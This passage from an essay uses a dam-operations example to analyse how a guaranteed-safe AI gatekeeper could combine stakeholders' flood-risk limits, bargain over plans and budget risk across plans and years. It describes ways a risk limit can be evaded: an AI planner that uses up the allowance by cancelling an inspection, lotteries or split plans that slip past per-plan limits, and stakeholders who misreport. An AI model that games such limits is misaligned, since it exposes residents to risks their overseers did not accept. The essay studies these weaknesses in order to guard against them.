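The weights w(i) add up to 1. The base-10 logarithms of the figures for the town are −3, −4 and −5. With equal weights they average −4, or a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the town has half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is −4.25, or about 1 in 18,000, and plan B fails.

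Averaging the logarithms gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights, the town can get the 1 in 100,000 it wants by naming 1 in 100 million, because −3, −4 and −8 average −5. The city can respond with a looser figure, but it can't go above a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. That would bring the average back to −4, and the town could then return it to −5 by naming 1 in 100 billion. The town can always name a lower figure. Any stakeholder with some weight can even make the combined limit zero by naming zero, which amounts to a veto. The organisers could refuse figures below, say, 1 in 10 million, but the lowest permitted figure would then partly determine the limit.

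Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, shows that this weakness is hard to avoid. He studies how a community should combine its members' ranges of acceptable conduct, as a court does when it applies "community standards". His "endpoint rules" put people's cut-offs in order and pick the one in a fixed position, such as the highest or the median. A stakeholder's tolerance is also a range, from 0 up to p(i, j), so the strictest, median and loosest rules are all endpoint rules. Miller proves that only endpoint rules treat everyone alike, give nobody a reason to misreport, and shift the result by a constant whenever everyone's range shifts by that constant. On a logarithmic scale, the last condition means that if everyone becomes ten times stricter, so does the limit. An equal-weight average meets the first and last conditions but is not an endpoint rule, so it must give somebody a reason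 to misreport.

Treating everyone alike is attractive when a whole community has to live under the same standard, but much less so when one party bears nearly all the risk. The own-boundary rule deliberately treats stakeholders differently.

### Bargaining over the limits

In its 2024 call for sociotechnical projects, ARIA asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences. By bargaining, the parties can reach agreements that the other rules don't produce, because they can trade one entry in the grid for another, or for money. The farms gain 4 from plan B and only 2 from plan A, so they could spend part of the difference on flood barriers in the town. In return, the town might relax its limit to 1 in 10,000. Both could be better off than under plan A.

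If every stakeholder has to sign, each has a veto, and the dam keeps its present rules if they can't agree. A majority then can't expose the town to a risk it rejects. But the limit may depend on the town's income, since a poor town might accept a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a sum that a rich town would refuse.

Bargainers also have good reason to misreport. The town can get a better price by exaggerating its fear of floods, and the farms can pay less by understating how much they would gain from plan B. How much this matters depends on what the parties already know about one another. The farms' likely profits are fairly easy to estimate from crop prices, but nobody outside the town can check how frightened its residents are.

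### Approving plans instead of naming numbers

Few people can readily state p(i, j), so another approach is to show them the plans and ask which ones they accept. Markus Brill's ARIA project, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, set out to develop methods for combining stakeholders' views on acceptable risk thresholds and safety conditions for a gatekeeper. It has supported at least one paper that does this using approvals.

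In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given how each voter values them and which ones each voter accepts. Much like a gatekeeper, the society may pass any number of options, including none, and someone else later chooses among those that pass. The paper gives three grounds for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

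Their preferred rule for the first two is the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. A group of voters who all reject a plan can block it if the group's size, divided by the number of voters who accept the plan, exceeds the share of plans that the group does not unanimously rank above it. Small groups can therefore block only the plans they like least, while larger groups can block more. A plan needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass.

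In the dam example, the farms, the town and the city each count as one voter and accept the plans that meet their figures for the town. Only the town rejects plan B, so the ratio of rejecting to accepting voters is 1/2. The town ranks only plan A above B, so the share of plans it does not rank above B is 2/3. Since 1/2 is smaller than 2/3, plan B is not blocked. The town and the farms reject plan C and only the city accepts it, so the ratio is 2, which exceeds the corresponding share of 1/3, and they block it. Dong and colleagues also offer an optional second step for clearly better options. Because everyone accepts plan A, this step removes plan B, even though all three groups gain more from B than from A.

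The result changes if each resident has a vote. The 5,500 people on the farms and in the town reject plan C, and the 200,000 in the city accept it. The ratio of rejections to acceptances is 0.0275, below 1/3, so C passes. With 100 plans to choose from, the town's 5,000 residents could be sure of blocking only the two they liked least. The rule protects minorities in proportion to their numbers, which makes sense when everyone is affected in much the same way. Protecting the people below a dam would require weighting their votes by their exposure.

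Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five collections of votes, including 60 sets built from a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. A simple majority threshold let through at least one option that a minority had a proportional claim to block in 37 of those 60 sets and in 50 of 319 votes on AI-generated answers to ethical questions. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never let such an option through, as their theorems guarantee. The problem is therefore common in such data, but the experiments can't show whether people would consider the rule's results fair.

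*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) has a stricter goal, which is to meet every stakeholder's private minimum standard at once. A proposal can be a random mixture of plans, such as a 90% chance of one plan and a 10% chance of another. A computer generates a mixture, and the stakeholders answer only yes or no. Anyone who says no is shown further mixtures until their answers determine exactly which ones they would accept. The computer then generates a new mixture consistent with all the answers so far. The process ends with a mixture that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. ARIA funded this work as well, and Goldberg belongs to Brill's team.

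If the organisers can prove that no mixture of the plans satisfies every stakeholder, they know to design safer plans instead of searching for a compromise. Such a proof can be short. With three plans, it needs the demands of at most three stakeholders, even if thousands took part. The number of questions still grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, because anyone who hasn't answered might object.

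With a mixture of plans, it is unclear whether a limit applies to the combined risk before the draw or to the risk of the plan drawn. A 1 in 11 chance of plan B and a 10 in 11 chance of plan A gives the town a combined flood risk of 1 in 100,000, which is its limit. But if plan B is drawn, the town's flood risk for the season is 1 in 10,000. A resident who accepted the mixture beforehand could reasonably object afterwards, and a gatekeeper that checked the plan after the draw would reject plan B.

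Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful, and Choo and colleagues set aside the possibility of strategic answers. The thresholds in both papers also apply to how much a person values an option overall, so turning them into p(i, j) would require separating the risk from the benefits. Lying is the more pressing of the two problems for a gatekeeper that decides whether profitable plans go ahead.

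### When stakeholders believe different things

Stakeholders' agreement can be misleading when their beliefs differ. Suppose an AI system proposes plan D, which keeps the reservoir full in spring. In a dry summer, the farms can irrigate but the town's taps run low. In a wet summer, the fields are waterlogged but the town earns money from hydroelectricity.

| | Farms | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
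| Dry summer | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Wet summer | −6 | +4 | −2 |

The farms put the chance of a dry summer at 80%, so they expect to gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 from plan D. The town puts the chance of a wet summer at 80% and also expects to gain 2, so both vote for the plan. But whatever the weather, one side gains 4 and the other loses 6, so together they lose 2. The farms gain on average only if the chance of a dry summer is above 60%, and the town only if it is below 40%, so no single estimate of that chance could justify both votes.

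Mongin (2015) calls agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin argues that the principle shouldn't apply when people prefer the option for conflicting reasons. For example, two countries may both want to go to war because each is sure it will win.

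Stakeholders can also agree on a limit only because their disagreements about tolerable risk and about the verifier cancel out. Suppose the town would accept a real flood risk of 1 in 100,000 but thinks the verifier overstates the risk tenfold, so it asks for a certified bound of 1 in 10,000. The city would accept a real risk of 1 in 1,000 but thinks the verifier understates it tenfold, so it also asks for 1 in 10,000. Every rule in the earlier table except bargaining would give that limit, and the stakeholders would probably see no need to bargain. If the city is right about the verifier, the town could face 100 times the risk it meant to accept.

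An obvious remedy is to average everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities, average their values into one scale of gains, and choose the plan with the best expected result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this can't work in general. They made four assumptions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
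- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when all its members prefer another.

Only a dictatorship over beliefs satisfies all four, meaning the group would have to adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's. Plan D shows why they conflict. If the group counts the farms' and the town's gains equally, it expects to lose 2 under any belief about the weather, so it rejects a plan that both members want.

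Mongin's argument is a reason to weaken the fourth assumption. If unanimity is binding only where people agree on the probabilities, the group can again average both beliefs and values. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives. Under some mild further conditions, he finds that the group must average values in the ordinary way and beliefs geometrically, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the beliefs. His result concerns how likely people think something is, rather than how much risk they would tolerate, so it does not by itself support the logarithmic average of tolerances.

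### What a shared credal set would change

Instead of averaging, the stakeholders can put every credible view of the dam into one credal set. If the city's evidence suggests that the verifier understates the chance of a flood tenfold, the modellers add that possibility and the bound rises tenfold. The city can then state its tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and the town its tolerance of 1 in 100,000 against the same bound, which makes their real disagreement clear. Plan D would also fare badly, because if the chance of a dry summer could be anything from 20% to 80%, each party faces an expected loss of 4 at its own worst end of the range.

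The drawback is that the most pessimistic view in the shared credal set determines the bound. If the town's hydrologist persuades the modellers to raise the highest daily chance of a storm from 0.02 to 0.04, plan B's bound doubles to 1 in 5,000 and the plan fails under the median rule. A stakeholder who lost the argument over the limit could therefore block the plan by widening the set, and the farms could try to get it approved by narrowing the set. Whoever audits the world model should require both sides to support their proposed changes with rainfall records.

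## Trading the risk limit against a plan's benefits

Several plans may meet the limit the stakeholders set, and someone has to choose among them. A designer can account for safety in that choice in two ways. A hard-limit design lets the stakeholders bargain only over plans that meet the limit. A weighted-harm design has no limit. It assigns the harm a numerical value and subtracts the expected harm from each party's gain, and the stakeholders then bargain on the basis of these reduced gains.

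### Bargaining within a limit

Both designs need a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one plan according to what each party gains over the status quo. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposed the best-known one, which chooses the plan with the largest product of gains. A product favours an even division. Gains of 3, 3 and 3 multiply to 27, while gains of 7, 1 and 1 multiply to 7, although both add up to 9. The rule also doesn't require comparing one party's units with another's. If the farms counted their gains in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, every plan's product would rise a thousandfold and the ranking would stay the same.

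Let G(i, π) be stakeholder i's gain from policy π over the status quo, leaving out any flood damage. As before, L(j) is the limit for j's boundary, and r(j, π) is the certified bound for it. The hard-limit design is then:

maximise G(1, π) × G(2, π) × … × G(n, π)

subject to r(j, π) ≤ L(j) for every j

No gain may be negative, because two losses would otherwise multiply to a positive number.

At the dam, the products are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for plan A, 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 for plan B and 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 for plan C. If the town's limit is 1 in 1,000, all three plans pass and C wins. B wins if the limit is 1 in 10,000, and A wins if it is 1 in 100,000. The riskiest plan that passes wins in each case, so bargaining adds nothing to the limit here.

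Operations researchers have worked on problems like this since the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance-constrained programming. The planner maximises a benefit while keeping the probability that some condition holds at or above a stated level. For example, a refinery might minimise its costs while keeping a 95% chance of meeting winter demand for heating oil. At the dam, the condition is that the town stays dry, and its probability must be at least 0.9999.

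A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, applies a similar idea to a policy that acts every day. The planner maximises the expected total benefit while keeping the expected total of some measure of harm below a bound. If that measure is 1 on the day of the first flood and 0 on every other day, its expected total is the probability of a flood, so the bound is p.

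The textbook version assumes a single benefit and one known set of probabilities. A gatekeeper must account for several stakeholders and a credal set (a set of candidate probability distributions), which makes the search harder. In his 2024 call for sociotechnical projects, Dalrymple asked for methods that could explore the Pareto frontier, meaning the policies under which no one can gain without someone else losing, and find the bargained policy on it in a reasonable number of iterations.

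### Putting a price on the flood

The priced-harm design needs a figure H(i) for how bad a violation would be for stakeholder i, in the same units as i's gains:

maximise [G(1, π) − H(1) r(1, π)] × … × [G(n, π) − H(n) r(n, π)]

Each bracket must again be at least zero, so nobody has to accept a plan whose expected harm to them exceeds their gain.

Suppose a flood does H units of harm to the town, and ignore the far smaller risks to the farms and the city. Plan B scores 4 × (3 − 0.0001H) × 3, or 36 − 0.0012H. Plan C scores 6 × (5 − 0.001H) × 2, or 60 − 0.012H. B scores higher than C when H exceeds about 2,222, and A scores higher than B when H exceeds about 23,400.

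| Cost of a flood to the town | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 36 | 60 | C |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 34.8 | 48 | C |
| 3,500 | 8.0 | 31.8 | 18 | B |
| 25,000 | 7.9 | 6 | Town loses overall | A |

If one unit is worth £100,000 a year to the town, the £350 million flood priced earlier comes to 3,500 units, and B is the better plan. If a unit is worth £200,000, the same flood comes to only 1,750 units, and C is better. The stakeholders now have to agree on this exchange rate instead of a tolerated probability. I doubt most residents would find it any easier to say how many good harvests would make up for a flooded home.

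Another difficulty is that the formula multiplies H by the certified bound, so a wide credal set counts against a plan exactly as real danger does. If the modellers knew nothing about storms, plan B's bound would be 1 in 200. With a flood loss of 3,500 units, the town's expected loss would then be 17.5, against a gain of 3. In his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple points to a rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that could reduce this effect. The rule weights each distribution in the set by its plausibility. It then calculates each plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does under a given distribution than the best available plan would have done, and picks the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

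A score that weighs a plan's benefits against its risk of violation also doesn't fit neatly into the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded evaluations of the state of the world from specifications. A designer would therefore have to cap the gains, justify the cap, and rescale the score.

### What a stricter limit costs

The two designs are closely related because every limit implies a price. Let V(p) be the largest yearly benefit, in money, that any plan can achieve under a limit of p. The implied price, called the shadow price, is the rate at which V(p) rises with p. Suppose loosening the dam's limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000 would let the operators store slightly more water, worth £500 a year to the farms. The shadow price is then £500 divided by the 0.000001 increase in probability, or £500 million per flood.

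A planner with no risk limit would choose the same plan if it counted each expected flood as a £500 million cost, provided that each further increase in risk brings a smaller benefit than the last. A flood would cost £350 million, so at the margin the limit costs the farms £500 for every £350 of flood damage it prevents. Knowing this, the town may well still think the security is worth the price. A regulator that published a shadow price for each dam could also see whether its limits implied a price of £500 million per expected flood at one dam and £5 million at another.

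With only three plans, a shadow price can mislead. At a limit of 1 in 5,000 it is zero, because loosening the limit slightly lets no new plan pass, even though plan C would pass at 1 in 1,000. The regulator should therefore also publish the next plan that would pass and how much each stakeholder would gain or lose from it. Here, moving from plan B to plan C would give the farms and the town 2 more units each, but the city would lose 1, so the city has a selfish reason to defend the stricter limit. A single figure for the benefits lost to caution would not show this.

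These figures rest on gains that the stakeholders report themselves, and the farms would like the losses from caution to look large. Publishing the figures also gives anyone lobbying for a looser limit a convenient number to quote. I still think publishing them is better than withholding them, since the limit sacrifices benefits whether or not anyone calculates them.

### Changing the fallback or the bargaining rule

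A party's gain depends on what it would have without a deal. Suppose the city could build its own pumping station, worth 1.5 units to it, if no plan went ahead. Its gains from plans A, B and C fall to 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the products become 2, 18 and 15. The solution is now plan B, the city's favourite, even with a limit of 1 in 1,000. The city's option to build the station cuts the town's flood risk tenfold, even though the station will not be built.

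Parties therefore have a reason to improve their own fallback or damage someone else's. The farms could get plan C back by threatening to tie up the pumping station in court for years. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargaining where threats matter. The extension is sensible as a prediction of how tough bargainers behave, but a gatekeeper that rewarded threats would protect a town poorly. Whoever runs the process should fix the status quo before the bargaining begins.

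The status quo also matters when the parties put a value on harm, because only the risk a plan adds should count against it. If the town already floods once in 1,000 years under the present rules, plan C adds no risk and plan B removes nine-tenths of the existing risk. B and C still break even when a flood's harm is valued at 2,222 units, since the same existing risk is subtracted from both. But A now never overtakes B, however bad a flood would be, because both remove most of the existing risk and B brings larger gains to everyone.

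There are also reasonable alternatives to Nash's rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two parties. Nash assumed that removing an option nobody chose should not change the result. Their solution instead selects the efficient outcome where each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

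A simple version for three parties picks the plan where the smallest of the parties' fractions is largest. Suppose the pumping station is worth only 1 unit and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The city's gains are then 1, 2 and 1, and the products are 4, 24 and 30, so Nash's rule selects C. But the city gets only half of its best case under C, while the lowest fraction under B is the town's 3/5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects B. The choice between the two rules' axioms, which are not about floods, therefore changes the town's flood risk by a factor of ten.

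### Planners that use up the allowance

The incentive to use the whole allowance of risk is easier to see when an AI system can design thousands of variants than when it chooses among three fixed plans. Suppose a plan's risk is 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The planner finds that cancelling an inspection of the water-level sensor would save the farms £100 a year and raise the risk exactly to the limit, so it cancels the inspection. The expected flood damage rises by 0.00009 × £350 million, or £31,500 a year.

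ALARP, the British rule that operators must reduce risk until further safety would be grossly disproportionate in cost, suggests a remedy. The designer keeps the limit but also charges for the risk below it, multiplying the expected harm by a factor k:

maximise the product of [G(i, π) − k H(i) r(i, π)], subject to r(j, π) ≤ L(j) for every j

With k = 1, the planner keeps the inspection unless cancelling it would save more than £31,500. With k = 10, the saving has to exceed £315,000. The penalty therefore stops the planner from giving up safety for small savings. For the original three plans, though, the result depends heavily on k. If a flood costs 3,500 units and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the planner chooses plan B for any k from 1 up to about 6.7, and plan A above that. "Grossly disproportionate" could easily mean a k of 5, which selects plan B, or 10, which selects plan A. The designer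 also has to put a price on the flood again, which supporters of a hard limit had hoped to avoid.

Another remedy is to write specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to relieve the pressure to keep optimising, and the features in davidad's Open Agency draft can also be satisfied completely because their maximum score is zero. This guards against a planner that would do anything to make a plan slightly safer. But the planner could still drop the inspection, because a bound of 1 in 10,000 satisfies the limit completely and the pressure to keep optimising comes from the gains, which have no maximum.

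Capping the gains would remove that pressure. Each stakeholder could name a gain that is good enough, and the planner would choose the safest plan that gives everyone at least that much. If 2 units each is enough, all three plans qualify and A is the safest. If everyone demands 3, only B qualifies. The town's risk would then depend on these targets, and the farms would have an incentive to ask for a high one.

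A commenter on davidad's draft thought a small example should exist in which the only policies that satisfy the theorem optimise in some new and milder way. The commenter reported that davidad agreed and intended to demonstrate it.

### Plans just above the limit

A hard limit ignores what a rejected plan would have achieved. Suppose a plan has an annual flood risk of 1.5 in 10,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000, but would save two lives a year by keeping the hospital supplied with water during droughts. If a flood kills 50 people, the excess risk amounts to 0.00005 × 50, or 0.0025 expected deaths a year. The gatekeeper still rejects the plan because the limit covers only floods.

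This case is rather artificial, since a planner could usually trim such a plan until it passed. Dalrymple's thesis describes one way, a backup policy with stronger safety guarantees but weaker performance that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. Suppose that 95% of plan C's flood risk falls on days with a storm warning. If the operators could switch to plan A's rules on those days, the risk would drop to about 1 in 20,000, and the combined plan would pass easily. It would also keep most of C's benefits if storms are rare. But switching only works if the reservoir is low enough when the warning arrives, so the world model must include the switch.

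The problem is worse for plans that can't be scaled down, such as a decision to build a second dam. The designer could allow exceptions for these plans, perhaps with the consent of the people who would bear the excess risk. If exceptions become routine, the committee that approves them will in effect set the limit.

### Lotteries over plans

Like the earlier mixture of plans A and B, a lottery can get plan C past a limit that applies only on average. By itself, C fails a limit of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of ten. But a lottery that gives C a 9.9% chance and A the remaining 90.1% has a flood risk of

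0.099 × 0.001 + 0.901 × 0.000001 = 0.0000999,

which passes. The solver wouldn't choose this lottery while plan B is available, because the product of the expected gains is only about 11, against B's 36. Without plan B, it would prefer the lottery to A's certain 8.

At other limits, the solver would choose a lottery even with B on the list. Under a limit of 1 in 2,000, it can give plan C a 4 in 9 chance and plan B the rest. This lottery beats B because the product of its expected gains is about 48.6. The town would end up with plan C, whose risk is twice the limit, in nearly half of all draws.

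Such lotteries also arise outside this example. Nash's theory allows the parties to agree on a lottery, and the best policy in a constrained Markov decision process often has to randomise to use its allowance exactly. The Open Agency solver may randomise too, and its public source of random numbers prevents a developer from quietly discarding a draw and trying again. A developer who could do that would have a better than even chance of getting plan C from the 9.9% lottery within seven attempts.

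The lottery does keep the town's total risk below the limit, but its randomness differs from the rain's because people can act between the draw and the flood. Once C comes up, the operators know they are about to run a plan with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and they could still stop.

The simplest fix is to require every plan in the lottery to meet the limit by itself. The solver could still use a lottery for fairness, for instance to choose between two safe plans when one favours the farms and the other the city.

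### One catastrophe per millennium

In an online discussion of guaranteed-safe AI, a critic worried that a system built to be cautious would be far too cautious. It might do nothing, or it might lock the world into whichever path its specifications scored as least harmful. That path could be unpleasant, because the specifications describe what is safe and leave out most of what people want.

A defender of the approach agreed that its most likely failure was a system that does nothing. But he thought some ambitious tasks could avoid this, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a fixed script. He replied to the concern about locking the world in that a system needs only to keep the risk below a reasonable threshold, such as one catastrophic event per millennium. Forcing the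 world onto a single path would narrow the range of possible futures much more than that requires.

He proposed an objective that would penalise the excess. Roughly, the designer takes the futures that might have happened anyway, keeps only those in which the goal is met, and asks the system to make the actual future resemble them as closely as possible. At the dam, the operators could prevent floods in occupied homes by buying out every household and emptying the town. But people still live in the town in most of the ordinary futures where it stays dry, so this plan would score badly.

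The critic was not persuaded, because a threshold of one catastrophe per millennium still permits every future that avoids whatever the specification counts as a catastrophe, and it wasn't obvious that most of those futures would be good. The penalty could also do harm, because people want many things that no specification mentions to be highly likely. For example, a plan that happened to ensure clean drinking water in every drought might lose points for that certainty. The defender had also suggested giving the system goals that expire after a fixed time, but the critic asked whether the guarantee would then expire too.

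I think the defender is right that a threshold helps with paralysis. A planner that had to minimise risk would choose plan A over plan B even if B fed a million more people, whereas a planner with a limit of 1 in 10,000 is free to choose B. The critic is right that the value of this freedom depends on how good the planner's objective is. The figure of once per millennium was only an illustration, and a permissive one, since it equals 1 in 1,000 a year, the flood risk of plan C.

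### Whether to keep the hard limit

The best reason to keep a hard limit is that it protects a minority from being overridden by others who claim larger benefits. Suppose that a flood would be a loss of 3,500 units to the town, and that the stakeholders include this harm in the plans' scores, so that B beats C by 31.8 to 18. The farms now claim that plan C is worth 12 units to them instead of 6. C's score doubles to 36, so C is chosen and the town's flood risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Whether the farms are lying or crop prices really have doubled, each plan would affect the town exactly as it did before. Under a hard limit of 1 in 10,000, plan C would fail however large a gain the farms claimed.

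Nash's product gives the town some protection even without a risk limit. If a flood did more than 5,000 units of harm, plan C would leave the town worse off overall, and no gain to the farms could make up for that, as it could under a simple sum of gains. But the product protects only the parties to the bargain. The 100 residents by the river could lose heavily under a plan that benefits the town as a whole, unless they are included as a separate party.

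The case against a hard limit is that it ignores a plan's benefits, which often go to the same people the limit is meant to protect. McCarthy's view that a greater good can justify a greater risk seems right for the hospital's water supply, but a fixed p doesn't allow for it. Strict limits may also weaken the incentive to use safeguarded systems. Dalrymple argues that countries would have reason to develop powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this path took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. Those figures come from a simplified game-theoretic model and deserve little weight individually, but the underlying point is serious. If strict limits make safeguarded systems hardly worth using, some developers will use unsafeguarded ones.

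On balance, I would keep a hard limit and price the risk below it, as in the formula with k. The limit then has to rule out only the risks that no benefit to other people could justify, so it can be looser than a limit used without pricing. In the dam example, the stakeholders could set it at 1 in 1,000. Plan C would pass, but at 3,500 units per flood the pricing would still select B. However, the farms' inflated claim would then get C selected, because C is within the limit. A looser limit is therefore safe only to the extent that someone can check the claimed gains.

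## Adding up risk over many plans and years

So far, we have checked each plan against the limit separately. Plan B just meets a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, and it will keep meeting it every year if the dam and the weather stay the same. But someone who lives in the town for 50 years faces that risk 50 times. A hundred AI-run projects could also each meet the limit while exposing the same town to a hundred risks at once.

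### Two formulas

Suppose that n plans each have a probability p of causing a violation and that the violations are independent. Each plan avoids a violation with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula covers one plan renewed for n years. If plan B is renewed for 50 years, the town's chance of a flood over that time is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For plan C, with its yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the 50-year chance is about 4.9%. A hundred separate plans for the same town, each certified at 1 in 10,000 a year, add up to about 1% a year.

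Independence is a strong assumption. A wet decade raises the chance of a storm in every year of it, and the same worn sensor may stay in place throughout. Adding the risks, as the verifier did with the dam's daily chances, does without the assumption. Mathematicians call this the union bound:

P(at least one violation) ≤ p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

The right side can't be smaller than the left. The left side includes the probability of each history that contains a violation once, while the right side includes it once for every plan that causes a violation in that history.

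The sum can be far too high when plans fail together. If the hundred plans all fail in the same storm and at no other time, the chance of at least one violation is still 1 in 10,000. Adding certified bounds can also overstate the total because each bound comes from the worst distribution in the credal set, and two plans may have different worst distributions. Suppose one plan has a 1 in 10,000 flood risk after a wet spring and none after a dry one, another has the reverse, and nobody knows how likely a wet spring is. Their certified bounds add up to 2 in 10,000. A verifier that checked both plans in one world model could certify 1 in 10,000 for the pair.

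### Two skiers and a rifle

Moral theories that absolutely forbid certain acts have the same difficulty, as Jackson and Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Their example runs as follows, with invented percentages:

1. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, a different ten in each case, unless someone shoots the skier first.
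2. The woman with the rifle accepts a theory that tells her to kill a deliberate attacker to save others but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person who is a threat only by accident. She can't tell whether either skier knows about the avalanche.
3. Her theory therefore needs a threshold. It forbids shooting a skier whose chance of being innocent is above 10%.
4. Each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. She may shoot the first, and she may shoot the second.
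5. If she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. The theory forbids that.

Yet shooting both skiers is just shooting one and then the other. Jackson and Smith add that she might be able to kill both with a single bullet. That looks like one act with a 17% risk, so the theory seems to forbid it while allowing her to kill them with two bullets.

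*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) extends the argument to any theory on which some consideration outweighs every possible amount of some lesser good. One example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can support two struggling artists or give the money to the poor, and each artist has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift to an artist is a mistake when judged alone, but the donor should support both because their combined chance of producing a masterpiece passes the threshold.

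A gatekeeper with a hard limit has this structure, because it rejects any plan above the limit, however large the benefit. Huemer's remedy is to give every consideration a finite weight W, so that a probability p of violating it counts for p × W. Assigning each flood a harm of 3,500 units does the same. Plan B's expected harm to the town is then 0.35 units a year, or 0.7 over two years, whether the operators submit those years as one plan or two.

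### Replies to the argument

The Journal of Philosophy published two replies in May 2008. In one, as Huemer approximates it, Patrick Hawley argues that the two shots are not morally independent, because shooting the first skier uses up most of the risk the woman may take, so she may no longer shoot the second.

Huemer objects that this rule would shut down the courts. Even if every conviction carried a thousandth of the permitted risk of punishing an innocent person, the combined risk over millions of trials would far exceed the limit. If the limit instead applies separately to each juror's own verdicts, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror needs only 95%.

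Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the prohibition depends on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 9% risk of being killed while innocent, but nobody faces the combined 17% risk. The woman may therefore shoot both, whether she uses one bullet or two. The same reasoning permits criminal trials, since a trial system is almost certain to convict somebody wrongly but exposes any given person to little risk.

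This reply has the same flaw that McCarthy's poisoned river example revealed in per-person limits. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a starker case, in which a man's drive to buy running shoes will release a virus from his car and kill one person somewhere on Earth, though no one can predict whom. The dam case has a simpler problem, which Huemer also raises. The individual view separates risks only when they fall on different people, but a resident who stays in the town faces the risk from all 50 years of plan B.

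Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible and thinks people already reason this way. An office worker who sometimes brings a dog to work imposes a tiny risk on an allergic colleague, who would be harmed only if trapped with the dog in a broken lift. The worker then becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. No single ride is riskier than before, but bringing the dog every day is wrong, although bringing it occasionally would still be fine. On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of act, such as "endangering someone", which have no exact numerical boundary, and a long series can be a different kind of act from its parts.

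In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a theory that judges each act only by whether its own risk crosses a fixed threshold can't meet four conditions at once: reach a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, forbid some acts that aren't certain to violate a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The result still holds if risk is measured by its expected size or its variance. A theory could avoid the problem by declaring one level of description correct, so that nobody may redescribe a sequence of acts as a single act or the reverse. Lee-Stronach thinks other kinds of absolutism can meet all four conditions, for instance by comparing the available acts with one another.

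A verifier could apply several of these replies. Hawley's reply requires a record of past risks and a rule about whose risks go into it. The reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch requires a separate bound for each person, and the same record whenever two plans affect the same person. Huemer's pricing requires no record. But a verifier can't apply Tenenbaum's view until people specify which acts belong together, because that is a judgement about what the acts are for. He treats running a justice system as a different act from holding each trial. It is at least as hard to say whether running a dam for 50 years is one act or 50.

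### What counts as one plan

If a gatekeeper limits the risk of each plan, a developer can get around the limit by splitting a plan into smaller ones. Plan C has a risk of 1 in 1,000 spread evenly over 100 days, or 1 in 100,000 a day, so it fails a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plan. But its developer could submit it as ten plans of ten days each. Each would have a risk of 1 in 10,000, so all ten would pass, and the town would face the same total risk as under plan C. A limit per developer is no better, because the developer can set up ten companies.

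The remedy is to set the limit for each boundary over a fixed period. For example, all approved plans together might be allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding the town this year. The total allowed risk then stays the same however applicants divide up their work. This is the privileged level of description that Lee-Stronach mentions, and people choose it by agreement because no fact about the acts determines which level is correct.

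Adding the certified bounds is still not enough if plans affect one another. Huemer gives the example of a bomb that becomes safe if someone cuts either the red wire or the blue wire but explodes if they cut both. Similarly, suppose two dams each release 60 units of water into a river that can hold 100 before it floods a town. Either release alone is safe, but together they would flood the town. If the verifier checks each dam's plan in a world model that omits the other, it certifies zero risk for each, and the union bound gives zero for the pair. The world model for each new plan therefore has to include the plans already approved, and the verifier has to recheck those as well.

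### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget starts with a total tolerated probability P for one boundary over a stated period. Each plan or year i then gets a share δ(i), and the shares may not exceed the total:

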